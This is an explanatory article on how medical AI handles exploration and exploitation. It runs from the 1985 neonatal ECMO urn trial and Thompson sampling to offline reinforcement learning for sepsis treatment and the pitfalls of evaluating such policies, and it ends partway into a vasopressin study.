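# Exploration and exploitation in medical AI: how systems learn to treat patients without harming them

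## The problem of learning a treatment by trying it on patients

Someone choosing between actions with uncertain results can explore or exploit. Exploring means choosing an action partly to learn its effect, even though another action looks better or safer. Exploiting means choosing the action that looks best on present knowledge. Anyone who chooses repeatedly and learns only from the results has to do some of each, because someone who only exploits may never find out that a first impression was wrong, and someone who only explores never uses what they learn.

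Software that recommends a drug dose or sets a nerve stimulator could improve by exploring, which means trying options whose effects are uncertain, but a single trial can injure a patient. Developers of medical AI therefore do most of the exploring in old hospital records or simulated patients, within a range of settings they believe to be safe, or under the supervision of a clinician who can refuse. The problem is much older than the software, and most of it already appears in a University of Michigan trial on twelve newborn babies, published in 1985, in which the learning system was in effect an urn of balls.

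### A trial whose odds changed with each result

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, or ECMO, takes over the work of the lungs for a few days. A pump draws blood out of a large vein, passes it across a membrane where it picks up oxygen, and returns it to the body while the lungs rest. Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985), in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, studied ECMO in babies whose lungs were so damaged or constricted that a ventilator on pure oxygen was not enough. They had reason to think it worked, because three centres had already tried it on 55 babies close to death, and 28 of the 40 who weighed more than 2 kg had survived. They wanted to enrol babies who, by their estimate, had at least an 80% chance of dying on conventional treatment.

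An ordinary trial would have tossed a coin for each baby. The Michigan group was unwilling to withhold a possibly lifesaving machine from about half the patients, so it chose "randomised play-the-winner", a method that no clinical study had used before. The method starts with an urn containing one ball for ECMO and one for conventional care. For each baby, the statisticians draw a ball and put it back, and the baby receives the treatment that ball represents. They then add a ball for the same treatment if the baby survives, or for the other treatment if the baby dies.

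The first baby had an even chance of either treatment, drew ECMO and survived. The urn then held two ECMO balls and one conventional ball, so the second baby had a 2/3 chance of ECMO, but drew conventional care and died. A third ECMO ball was added, which raised the chance of ECMO to 3/4. The next eight babies all drew ECMO and survived, and the chance of ECMO rose after each one, reaching 10/11 for the eighth. The draws then ended under a stopping rule fixed in advance, because ten ECMO balls had been added to the urn, and two more babies received ECMO without a draw. In total, eleven babies received ECMO and left hospital alive, and one received conventional care and died.

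Machine learning terms fit this trial closely. A policy is a rule for choosing a treatment or other action based on what is known about a patient. In this trial, the contents of the urn set the odds of each treatment for the next baby. A reward is the score given to an outcome, here a ball for survival. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by rewarding good outcomes over a sequence of decisions. The urn worked in a similar but much simpler way, since each baby needed only one decision and the draw did not depend on how sick the baby was.

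*Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025) sets out the fuller version for clinical use. The policy chooses an action *a* based on a state *s* (the patient's condition as recorded). The action leads to a reward *r* and a new state *s′* with probability p(*s′*, *r* | *s*, *a*). The aim is to maximize total reward over time, so a slower treatment can score higher than one that helps tonight but does damage next week. The formula assumes that the current state contains everything in the patient's history that matters for what comes next, but hospital charts rarely contain all of it.

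By the definition above, conventional care was the exploratory choice in Michigan, even though ECMO was the new treatment. The investigators already thought ECMO was better, and the urn's odds favored it after the first survivor, so treating a baby conventionally served mainly to produce knowledge.

The idea of using early results to choose treatments for later patients goes back to William Thompson, a researcher in Yale's pathology department. In *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another* (1933), he saw no objection to using data, "however meagre", as a guide when someone must act before more can be collected. He proposed computing the probability P that one treatment is better than the other, given the results so far, and giving that treatment to a share P of the next patients. His motive was ethical, and *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) quotes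 his hope of saving people "otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment". The rule is now called Thompson sampling and is used in a good deal of modern software.

Thompson's follow-up paper, *On the Theory of Apportionment* (1935), shows that a patient receives the worse treatment with probability 2P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the current favourite is better. If P is 0.9, the risk is 18%, compared with 50% for a coin toss and 10% for always picking the favourite. Thompson's method therefore adds 8 percentage points to the next patient's risk, compared with always picking the favourite, so that later patients can be treated on better information.

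If Thompson's rule is applied to the Michigan results with no initial preference between the treatments, the probability of assigning the next patient to ECMO is 2/3 after the first survivor, the same as with the urn. It rises to 5/6 after the death on conventional care and to about 0.99 by the end, so the rule would have favoured ECMO even more strongly than the urn did.

### Why the result convinced so few

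Bartlett and colleagues wrote that the study proved ECMO improved survival. Many readers did not accept this, since the trial's only evidence about conventional care came from one baby. Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, added that this baby had been the most severely ill in the study, and that the Michigan group had cited its past death rates without giving the data behind them. Another centre had meanwhile reported that all 15 of its babies with the same condition survived on a modified form of ordinary ventilation.

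*Efficient randomized-adaptive designs* (2009) attributes the failure to the high variability of the play-the-winner rule, but the low expected number of controls also contributed. Suppose ECMO always succeeds and conventional care always fails. Every baby then adds an ECMO ball, whichever treatment the draw gives, and baby number *k* has a 1/(*k* + 1) chance of conventional care. Over ten babies those chances add up to about two, so an average run would have had only two control patients, and 36% of runs would have had one or none. The Michigan group said afterwards that it should have started with two or three balls of each kind. Starting with three of each would have raised the expected number of controls to about three, probably still too few to settle the question.

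The strength of the evidence also depends on prior beliefs. Pawel and Held (2025) reanalysed the twelve results in *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization*. The probability that ECMO is better is 0.99 if one rules out in advance that the two treatments are equally good, but 0.86 if one initially gives that possibility a 50% chance. Someone who made the second assumption would not have stopped the trial.

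Ware and his colleagues in Boston ran a second trial from 1986, with a different safeguard. They randomised babies in equal numbers until one treatment had four deaths, and then gave everyone the other treatment. This cap on deaths resembles what engineers call conservative exploration, which limits exploration so that results stay above a stated safety level or close to those of standard care. The trial reached the cap after 19 babies, when 4 of 10 had died on conventional care and none of 9 on ECMO. The next 20 babies all received ECMO, and 19 of them lived.

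The four deaths on conventional care were fewer than expected. The Boston hospitals' charts from 1982 and 1983 showed 11 deaths among 13 comparable babies, and the trial's design assumed that only 20% would survive on conventional care, but 60% did. Ware conceded that the 13 were a subgroup chosen from 39 charts partly because its mortality was so high, and with groups this small the two death rates do not differ significantly. Still, the old records had probably made conventional care look worse than it was. The Michigan urn could not have corrected that impression, because it almost stopped assigning babies to conventional care.

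Donald Berry, a statistician at the University of Minnesota, argued in a comment printed with Ware's article that the evidence for ECMO was ample before the Boston trial began, and that randomly assigning babies to go without it was unethical. Critics had complained that if the two treatments were equally good, the Michigan design would still declare the new one superior half the time. Berry answered that this error rate averages over results that might have occurred but did not, and that a doctor should reason from the observed results. He also noted that the Michigan babies had generally been sicker than the Boston ones, which would account for some of the difference in death rates.

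A larger British trial, the *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996), compared referral to an ECMO centre with continued conventional care in 185 babies from 55 hospitals. In the ECMO group 30 of 93 babies died, compared with 54 of 92 in the conventional care group. The relative risk of death was 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.77), and one extra baby survived for every three or four referred. The organisers stopped recruiting early because the advantage was so clear. Elbourne, Field and Mugford (2002), in *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infants*, pooled all four randomised trials and found a relative risk of death of 0.44, based mostly on the UK data.

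The 1985 Michigan trial identified the better treatment but greatly overestimated its benefit. Its death rates were 0% with ECMO and 100% with conventional care, compared with 32% and 59% in the 1996 British trial. Berry was right that ECMO was better, but the sceptics were right that nobody yet knew by how much. In the British trial, 54 of the 92 babies on conventional care died, compared with about 30 who would have died at the ECMO group's death rate.

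The urn also had drawbacks. Macrae and Field, who worked on the UK trial, recall in *Our study 20 years on* (2016) that the poor quality of the two early American trials held back the spread of ECMO. According to *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2020), the ECMO controversy was also largely why, for the next 20 years, researchers made little use of designs that shift the odds of getting each treatment during a trial, until cancer trials such as I-SPY 2 took them up again.

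### What medicine has that games do not

A reinforcement learning program can lose millions of games of Go against itself and start again after each loss, but a patient can't be reset after a harmful treatment. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, writes that most medical reinforcement learning uses old records to avoid unacceptable exploration, and argues that the level of caution should depend on how reversible the action is. Careful experimenting can be appropriate for a low-cost phone message, while a drug or a device may need prior evidence and close oversight.

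Games also end with a score, usually soon. The Michigan group chose play-the-winner partly because it expected to know within days whether each baby would survive, and by that standard all eleven ECMO babies were successes. Three of them later died, one at 18 months after a brain bleed during treatment and the other two from conditions they were born with. By then, the statisticians had already credited ECMO with their survival. Pawel and Held note that shifting the odds of getting each treatment during a trial is often impractical when the outcome that matters takes years, as in most cancers. The usual solution is to reward an earlier sign instead, which works only as well as that sign predicts the real outcome.

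Patients are also scarce. In 18 months Michigan saw 50 newborns with severe respiratory failure, and 14 of them met the entry criteria. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) explains that finding the best treatment requires trying every option on some patients, so learning for future patients limits how well current ones can be treated. The patients treated during the learning phase are a small fraction of everyone who will ever benefit if the illness is common, but they may be the majority if it is rare.

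A patient or parent can also refuse a treatment. The Michigan doctors drew the ball before they spoke to the family, and asked for consent only if it assigned the baby to ECMO. They therefore didn't have to ask the parents of the baby given conventional care, even though that was the exploratory treatment. They argued that the baby would have received conventional care anyway, and that it would torment frightened parents to be offered two treatments when chance might then withhold one. The Boston trial used the same procedure with the approval of two ethics boards, though Ware admitted that keeping the control babies' parents uninformed raised difficult questions.

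### Exploring, adjusting and learning in use

People describe medical software as "adaptive" or "learning" when they mean quite different things, and the risks differ accordingly.

While on ECMO, the Michigan babies received heparin to stop blood from clotting in the tubes. The team raised or lowered the dose to keep the clotting time at about 250 seconds. The dose changed from hour to hour and from baby to baby, but the rule for setting it stayed the same. Much medical software works this way. A frozen model, one whose parameters do not change while it is in use, can adjust a patient's dose every five minutes for years without learning from the results.

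The urn was different because each baby's outcome changed how the next baby would be treated. This is online learning, which updates a policy from the results of its own actions while it is in use. In offline learning, developers instead fit a policy to records of past treatment and try no new actions.

Exploring during training can be harmless. To test his 1933 proposal, Thompson put ball bearings in a cut-down cardboard box, dulled some of them with copper sulphate, and let their order after a shake decide which of two imaginary treatments came next. When one treatment failed half the time and the other a quarter of the time, 10 of 100 patients received the worse one in one run and 13 in another. These bad choices hurt nobody because the patients were imaginary. Developers can now train or test a policy in a simulator, a computer model of patients, for the same purpose. The policy may explore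 freely there and then treat real patients as a frozen model.

A system can also learn in use without exploring, by always choosing the treatment that currently looks best and updating on the result. This is less cautious than it sounds, because the system gets no new evidence about a treatment it has stopped using. If the Michigan doctors had dropped conventional care for good after its one death, they could never have learned from their own records what doctors in Boston found, that 6 in 10 babies survived on it.

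### The order of evidence

Developers are supposed to collect evidence about a learned policy in stages, each a little riskier than the one before. Zhao describes six steps. The first four need no new patients and come before the policy influences anyone's care. Developers check that the problem makes clinical sense, that the records can support the comparison, that the policy does better when evaluated on those records, and that this result holds when the assumptions change. The fifth step is testing in live care, and the sixth is monitoring after launch.

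| Stage | What the developers do | Risk to patients | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Estimate from past cases how the new policy would have done | None | Reasons for treatment that the chart leaves out |
| Simulation | Let the policy act, and fail, on model patients | None | How far real patients differ from the model |
| Silent running | Run the system on live patient data and hide its output from staff | Very little | What staff would do with the advice |
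| Supervised use | Show the advice to clinicians who can refuse it | Some, behind a human check | Whether patients do better than they would have otherwise |
| Controlled trial | Compare care with and without the system, usually at random | Real, in both groups | Rare harms, and what changes later |

Zhao also places a test on data from elsewhere, such as another hospital, between simulation and silent running.

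The method in the first row is called off-policy evaluation. It uses records of patients treated under one policy to estimate how a new policy would have done. Its weakness is that the patients who get a treatment may differ from those who don't, because doctors choose treatments for reasons. If doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, the drug will look deadly in the records, and computation can't correct this unless the records also include how sick the patients were. The weakness of the method in the second row is the simulation gap, the difference between how a policy does in a simulator and how it does with real patients.

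Most published work stops early in this sequence. Zhao describes the field as having many policies but little evidence from interventions, and warns that a good score on historical data is not evidence that a policy will improve care. This is one reviewer's reading of selected literature, not a count of studies. The Boston charts are still a fair illustration of the warning, since careful doctors believed the 20% survival rate that the charts predicted for conventional care.

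### What a clean record proves

At every stage, someone will report that a system handled some number of cases without a harmful error. Statisticians use the rule of three to interpret such reports. If a system makes no harmful errors in *n* independent cases, its true rate of harmful errors could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence.

If each case carries the same probability *p* of a harmful error, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate, which is about −ln(0.05)/*n*, or roughly 3/*n*, when *p* is small. A hundred cases without a harmful error are therefore compatible with an error rate of 3%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 error-free cases, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If one harmful error occurs, the limit rises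 from 3/*n* to roughly 4.7/*n*.

Bartlett and colleagues did the same calculation at a stricter confidence level, 99%. They had 19 ECMO survivors in a row, including babies they treated after the trial, and concluded that the true survival rate was at least 78.5%. In the UK trial, 68% of the ECMO group survived, or at most 71% not counting deaths after discharge.

The arithmetic was correct, but it accounts only for chance in which patients were sampled. The British trial differed in other ways. About a fifth of its babies had a hole in the diaphragm, a defect with a much worse outlook, and 16% of those allocated to ECMO never received it. Assuming that cases are independent causes a similar problem with software. A frozen model that misjudges one kind of patient will misjudge similar patients in the same way, so 3,000 clean cases from a single clinic may provide very little evidence about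 patients the clinic rarely sees.

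## Sepsis: learning from hospital records with no new experiments

Sepsis is a runaway response to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Besides treating the infection, intensive-care doctors have to keep blood flowing to those organs. They do this mostly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Nobody knows the best mix for a given patient, and doctors differ widely in what they give. They revise the doses many times over several days and find out only at the end whether the patient lives.

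Reinforcement learning was made for problems like sepsis treatment, where a long chain of decisions leads to one late result. Hospitals also hold detailed records of tens of thousands of sepsis stays, so developers can use offline learning without putting new patients at risk. Doctors have already done the exploring, mostly without meaning to, by treating similar patients differently.

### How the AI Clinician works

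The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They used 17,083 sepsis admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays at a Boston teaching hospital. For each patient, they extracted 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, for up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. They divided this period into four-hour steps, up to 18 per patient.

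A clustering algorithm sorted all the four-hour snapshots into 750 groups by similarity, and each group became a state. There are 25 actions, each combining one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels. The fluid levels are based on the total given over four hours, from none to more than 530 mL. The vasopressor levels are based on the highest dose in that time, from none to more than 0.45 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. The reward is +100 if the patient is still alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with no intermediate rewards.

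By counting what happened next in the records, the developers estimated p(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the probability that a patient in state *s* who gets dose *a* moves to state *s′*. The value Q of each dose in each state then follows from one equation:

Q(*s*, *a*) = Σ p(*s′* | *s*, *a*) [ *r*(*s′*) + γ max Q(*s′*, *a′*) ]

The sum is over all possible next states. The discount γ, set at 0.99, makes a later reward count slightly less than an earlier one. Taking the maximum means assuming that the patient will get the best available dose at every later step. Once the values are known, the policy is a frozen model, a lookup table that gives the dose with the highest Q for each patient state.

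The developers left out of the table any transition that appeared fewer than five times in the records, which keeps the policy among doses that doctors gave fairly often. They also excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment as futile, because a learner would otherwise count stopping treatment as an attempt to save the patient.

They built 500 versions from different random samples of the Boston data, kept the one with the best lower confidence limit on held-out patients, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American hospitals. On the scale from −100 to +100, the doctors' actual treatment had an estimated value of 56.9 and the AI Clinician's policy 84.5. Under the policy, patients in the test hospitals would have received less fluid and more vasopressor, and would have been on a vasopressor 30% of the time instead of 17%.

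Komorowski and colleagues also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave the doses the AI Clinician would have chosen, and that it rose as the doctors' doses moved further from the AI's. This is weak evidence that the policy is good. If doctors gave no vasopressor 83% of the time and the policy would have given none 70% of the time, the two must have agreed on giving none at least 53% of the time. Their total agreement on vasopressor doses was 58%, so almost all of it came from times when the patient was on no vasopressor and the policy would not have started one. Those patients are generally less sick, and they would die less often whether or not the policy was any good.

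### Why a rarely used dose can look best

Offline learning tends to overrate treatments that doctors seldom used. Suppose that in some state every dose gives the same 80% chance of survival, and that doctors gave each of ten unusual doses to five patients. The chance that all five patients survive on a given dose is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and the chance that this happens for at least one of the ten doses is about 98%. When it does, a learner that picks the highest estimate will choose such a dose, with an estimated survival rate of 100%, over the usual dose, whose estimate is close to the true 80% because it comes from hundreds of patients. The AI Clinician's threshold of five sightings is too low to prevent this error.

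The error then spreads to earlier steps. Each step's value depends on the maximum value at the next step, so any state that leads to the overrated dose is overrated too. Neural networks worsen the problem because they estimate values even for doses that nobody in the records received, and there are no recorded outcomes to correct estimates that are too high.

An online learning system corrects this mistake by giving the overrated dose and lowering its estimate after some patients do badly. Offline learning can't try the dose and see the result, so the error stays in the policy until someone uses it.

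### Pessimism in place of experiments

The usual remedy is pessimism, which means marking a treatment down when the records contain little evidence about it. The standard version is conservative Q-learning, or CQL, which Kumar, Zhou, Tucker and Levine introduced in 2020. It finds the values Q that minimise

α { E[ log Σ exp Q(*s*, *a*) ] − E[ Q(*s*, *d*) ] } + ½ E[ (Q(*s*, *d*) − *y*)² ]

Here E means an average over the records, and *d* is the treatment that the doctor actually gave.

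- The squared term at the end is ordinary learning. It pulls the value of the doctor's treatment towards a target *y*, which is the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the next step.
- The term log Σ exp Q(*s*, *a*) runs over all possible treatments and behaves like a smooth maximum. Keeping it small pushes down whichever treatments currently look best, tried or not.
- The term − E[ Q(*s*, *d*) ] pushes the treatments that doctors really gave back up.
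- The number α sets how strong the pessimism is. At zero, only ordinary learning remains.

A treatment that doctors often use gets pushed down and up by similar amounts. One that looks excellent and hardly appears in the records gets pushed down and not much else. For a single decision, setting the slope of the expression to zero gives the size of the correction:

Q(*a*) = *y*(*a*) − α [ *m*(*a*) / *b*(*a*) − 1 ]

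In this formula, *b*(*a*) is the share of patients who received treatment *a*, and *m*(*a*) is exp Q(*a*) divided by the sum of exp Q over all treatments. With α at 1 and only two treatments, a new treatment that looks 2 points better than the usual one stays ahead by about 1 point if doctors used each half the time. If they used the new one on only 1 patient in 20, there is less evidence for it, so it ends up about 1.3 points behind and the policy chooses the usual treatment.

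This is a sensible way to avoid harm, but it shares a drawback with the Michigan urn. It lowers the estimate for a rarely used treatment that really is better, along with the estimates for those that only looked better by chance. Since the policy then never tries the better treatment, it gathers no evidence that could correct the estimate.

CQL also looks only at treatments. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* that a run of individually ordinary doses can still take a patient into a condition that the records hardly cover, where every prediction is a guess. Their method, OGSRL, first builds a model of how patients respond from the records. It then trains a policy inside that model, which amounts to exploring in a simulator, under two kinds of limit:

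maximise V*ᵣ*(π) subject to V*g*(π) ≤ *c₁* and V*h*(π) ≤ *c₂*

V*ᵣ* is the total reward expected under policy π. The function *g*, called a guardian, is a classifier that returns 1 when a combination of patient state and dose lies outside the region the records cover, and 0 otherwise. V*g* therefore measures how often the policy is likely to leave that region, and *c₁* caps it to limit doses whose effects are unknown. V*h* does the same for medical danger signs, here oxygen saturation below 92% and urine output below 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour, to limit doses whose bad effects the model can predict.

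Yan and colleagues tried this on 18,923 sepsis stays from MIMIC-III. Without the guardian, the learner almost never agreed with the doctors and received about a tenth of their reward. With the guardian, it agreed with them 55% of the time. They reported a 78% reduction in estimated mortality, from 6.3% to 1.4%, and a 51% increase in reward.

The comparison with and without the guardian is convincing, because it shows what an unrestrained learner does with a model built from limited data. The 78% figure is less convincing, because no patient received these treatments and the mortality figure is an estimate. The estimated mortality under the doctors' care was 6.3%, but 11.3% of patients in the AI Clinician study, drawn from the same database by slightly different criteria, died in hospital.

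The reward is also odd, because it is 1 divided by the SOFA score, a measure of organ failure on which higher is worse. An improvement from 2 to 1 therefore adds about 66 times as much reward as one from 12 to 11, so a policy can get most of its reward from patients who were never in much danger. Adding the guardian to plain CQL also raised estimated mortality, from 4.9% to 5.5%. This may well be because the guardian worked as intended and removed gains that existed only in the estimates.

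OGSRL has proofs that, given enough records, its policy will probably stay within what the records cover and do nearly as well as the best policy the data can support. The proofs hold only if the records accurately reflect the effects of treatments, which is a large assumption in a hospital.

### Testing a policy on patients who got something else

The AI Clinician's 84.5 came from off-policy evaluation, and the method was importance sampling. It asks how well patients did when their doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done, and then corrects for how unusual those patients were. Each record gets a weight, which is a product over all its steps:

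weight = Π [ π_new(*a* | *s*) / π_doctors(*a* | *s*) ]

If the policy always gives a dose that doctors gave half the time, a patient who got it counts double, to represent a similar patient who didn't. The estimate averages these weighted outcomes. Komorowski and colleagues used weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This makes the estimate somewhat biased, but it varies much less.

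This works well with one decision per patient but mostly fails with 18, because the policy has to match the doctors every time. If it has a 50% chance of agreeing with them at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance that it agrees throughout a full record is (½)¹⁸, or about 4 in a million. The 17,083 Boston admissions would then contain 0.065 matching records on average, so finding one would take about 15 databases of that size. Even the 79,073 admissions in the test set would contain only 0.3 on average.

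A policy is more likely to agree with the clinicians throughout some hospital stays than others. Short stays involve fewer decisions, and when a stable patient needs no vasopressor, the two will agree for days. The matches will therefore come disproportionately from easy cases, rather than from cases with the hard decisions, where a policy could help or kill someone.

Komorowski and colleagues knew about this problem and softened the policy for the evaluation. They assumed it would give its preferred dose 99% of the time and some other dose 1% of the time, so no record had a weight of exactly zero. But if that 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 doses, a single recorded dose that differs from the preferred one still cuts a record's weight by a factor of about 2,400, other things being equal, so a few records can easily end up with nearly all the total weight.

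The reported numbers fit that worry. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a patient who survives a full 18-step record is worth 100 × 0.99¹⁷, or 84.3. The AI Clinician's estimated value had a median of 84.5 and a lower quartile of 84.3. This may be a coincidence, but the formula would return about the same value if a handful of long-staying survivors dominated the average. In a further check, the researchers re-estimated the doctors' policy in 500 ways, and the AI Clinician came out clearly ahead in 66% of them. That is too few to support the abstract's claim that its value was "reliably higher".

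Criticism came quickly, some of it from people who had worked on the AI Clinician. Komorowski and two of his AI Clinician co-authors helped write a guideline on reinforcement learning in healthcare, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2019 with Omer Gottesman as first author. *EpiCare* (Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick, 2024) cites it for the claim that most medical datasets are too small for off-policy evaluation. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?*, also from 2019, Jeter and colleagues questioned the system, partly because of its four-hour steps. *Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) criticised the whole field for inconsistent evaluation measures and a lack of comparisons with simple or naive policies.

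Nobody can settle such an argument with real records, because nobody knows how the new policy would have done, but researchers can find out in a simulator. EpiCare simulates invented diseases with hidden states, 16 treatments, side effects and short courses of care. Hargrave and colleagues generated 131,072 patient histories for each of eight diseases, trained seven learning methods on them, and ran off-policy evaluation on the same number of new histories. Then they let each policy treat 1,000 simulated patients and compared the prediction with the result. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for three evaluation methods and five learners.

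| Learner | Importance sampling | Weighted importance sampling | Regression model of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 37.7 | 10.7 | 106.4 |
| Deep Q-network (no pessimism) | 35.4 | 10.9 | 93.5 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 37.1 | 35.0 | 46.9 |
| TD3+BC (partly imitates doctors) | 81.0 | 36.2 | 50.6 |
| Pure imitation of doctors | 2.3 | 2.3 | 12.3 |

CQL scored 79 on the first disease, and a simulated doctor following standard care scored in the forties, so an error of 38 is as large as the benefit the evaluation is supposed to detect. Weighted importance sampling, the AI Clinician's method, did best on CQL and the deep Q-network, with errors near 11, but it was off by 35 or more on three of the other learners. The only policies that all five evaluation methods estimated fairly well were those that mostly copied the doctors, which don't need this evaluation.

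On EpiCare, the learning methods did better than the evaluation methods. CQL, implicit Q-learning and the deep Q-network all beat standard care on average and caused fewer adverse events. But even the first to overtake standard care needed data from 2,048 patients, close to the 2,876 in the largest trial ever run with repeated randomisation. With fewer than 256 patients, the deep Q-network did worse than choosing treatments at random.

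The type of data mattered even more. The figures above come from simulated trials that assigned treatments partly at random, using a method modelled on Thompson sampling. When Hargrave and colleagues trained on records of standard care for the first disease instead, CQL's score fell from 79 to 54 and the deep Q-network's from 77 to −60. The simulated doctors were exploiting, as real doctors mostly do, so their records contained little about the alternatives. Pessimism kept CQL's score from falling as far as the deep Q-network's, but it could not make up for the missing experiments. Ordinary hospital records are much closer to the standard-care data than to the partly randomised trials.

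### When the order of events goes wrong

Dividing records into four-hour steps causes a problem that a larger sample would not fix. Suppose a patient's blood pressure collapses at 8:15, a doctor starts a vasopressor at 8:30, and by noon the pressure is back to normal. A typical pipeline averages the blood pressure between 8:00 and noon and pairs it with the vasopressor dose from the same window. The learner is therefore trained as if the doctor had seen fairly good blood pressure and then decided to give a vasopressor. But the average includes readings taken after the drug took effect, which the doctor could not have known at 8:30.

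Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo examined this mistake in *Off by a beat*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026. According to Emory University, where Tang works, they found it in 80% of the papers they checked that use reinforcement learning for sepsis, including their own earlier work. In nearly half of patient states, a policy trained on misaligned data would recommend too much or too little treatment. In simulations based on real records, the misaligned policies barely changed mortality, while correcting the alignment reduced it by 8–10%. Evaluation won't reveal the mistake if the test data are misaligned in the same way. Shifting the treatments by one step fixes the problem, because each decision is then paired with a summary of the time before it.

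This fix can still leave events in the wrong order, as Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) showed in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*. They studied 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions and identified when a nurse or doctor changed the dose in response to a high or low glucose reading. The change typically came 14 minutes after a high reading, so both events usually fall into the same window. Shifting the treatments then matches the dose change with the previous window's glucose, and the reading that prompted the change appears to come afterwards, as if the insulin had caused it. More than 70% of these pairs of readings and dose changes ended up in the wrong order.

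Averaging a patient's measurements over the same window as the treatment includes some taken after the treatment was given, while averaging over the previous window can make the causes of a treatment look like its effects. Shorter time steps help, but the problem occurred even with one-hour steps. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours. Frost and colleagues list it among several studies in which the choice of step size affects both the policy and its estimated performance.

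To measure the harm done by averaging data over four-hour periods, Frost and colleagues trained policies on data from simulated diabetes patients, whose insulin doses changed at irregular times, and then tested the policies on simulated patients. Policies trained on the original timings outperformed the policy that had generated the data, except for those that only imitated it, while all the policies trained on four-hour averages did worse than it. Yet retrospective evaluation of the policies trained on averaged data predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than they achieved.

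The evaluation method here was fitted Q-evaluation, a newer technique that trains a separate model to predict the results of one fixed policy and avoids the vanishing weights of importance sampling. It was fairly accurate on data with the original timings. Simulated diabetes with randomly timed decisions is quite different from sepsis, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But 43 of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed had resampled their data into regular steps. The recommended fix is fairly simple, which is to keep the real times and use a form of reinforcement learning that allows for unequal gaps between decisions.

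### Sick patients get more treatment

Reformatting the records cannot remove confounding, here the distortion that arises because doctors treat sicker patients more aggressively. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, found that this biased their learned policies against aggressive intervention. They developed a correction. They also had the system offer several acceptable treatments with a confidence level, instead of a single answer, and flag options that were rare in the data.

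CQL-style pessimism does not protect against confounding. It guards against overrating treatments with too few records, but confounding can distort the estimated effect of a treatment that appears in thousands. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, a recent study of steroid doses, used CQL and lists this among its limitations. It describes its policy as a source of hypotheses, not a rule for treatment.

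*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) gives the most detailed demonstration, using a Korean registry of 129,033 stroke patients, 44,894 of them from the period after guidelines changed in 2018. The policy made two decisions per patient, choosing among six drug strategies for preventing further strokes. The reward depended mainly on disability three months later, measured on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

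At first the learned policy appeared to beat the doctors. With a penalty added for early deterioration, fitted Q-evaluation estimated its advantage at 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). The E-value, a standard check, measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. Here it was 18, which would normally count as very robust.

Rhee then changed the reward. A patient who arrives with a mild stroke will probably score well at three months on almost any drug, so the raw score reflects how sick the patient was as well as how well the treatment worked. Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from information available before treatment, and rewarded the policy only for doing better than predicted. The advantage shrank to 0.0025, with a p-value of 0.29. When the outcome was disability after one year, the same change reduced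 the advantage from 0.0133 to slightly below zero. The E-value had not detected that severity was affecting the reward, because it tests for factors missing from the data and severity was recorded.

The correction can also remove some real benefit, about 27% of a true treatment effect by Rhee's own conservative estimate. If the original 0.0101 had all been a true effect, about 0.0074 would have been left, roughly three times what actually remained. Even the uncorrected figure was tiny, since one point on the disability scale is worth about 0.17 in reward. There is little evidence here of a useful treatment policy, with or without the correction.

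Rhee also criticises the AI Clinician for not confirming its result with fitted Q-evaluation. This is a little unfair to a paper from 2018, because the usual reference for that method dates from 2019. Rhee found that estimating a policy's value directly from its own learned Q-values in the stroke data gave results 5 to 131 times higher than fitted Q-evaluation did, but this doesn't apply to the AI Clinician, whose claim rested on importance sampling. Rhee's result for importance sampling is more relevant. The method was useless in the stroke data because the effective sample size was only 0.21% of the patients, or about 94 out of 44,894, even though each patient had only two decisions, compared with up to 18 for the AI Clinician.

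### A narrower question: when to start vasopressin

The best case for learning from records is probably a study with a much narrower goal, OVISS, which Kalimouttou and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2025. It used reinforcement learning to decide when patients with septic shock who were already on norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor, should start a second one, vasopressin. The study covered 14,453 patients in 232 hospitals.

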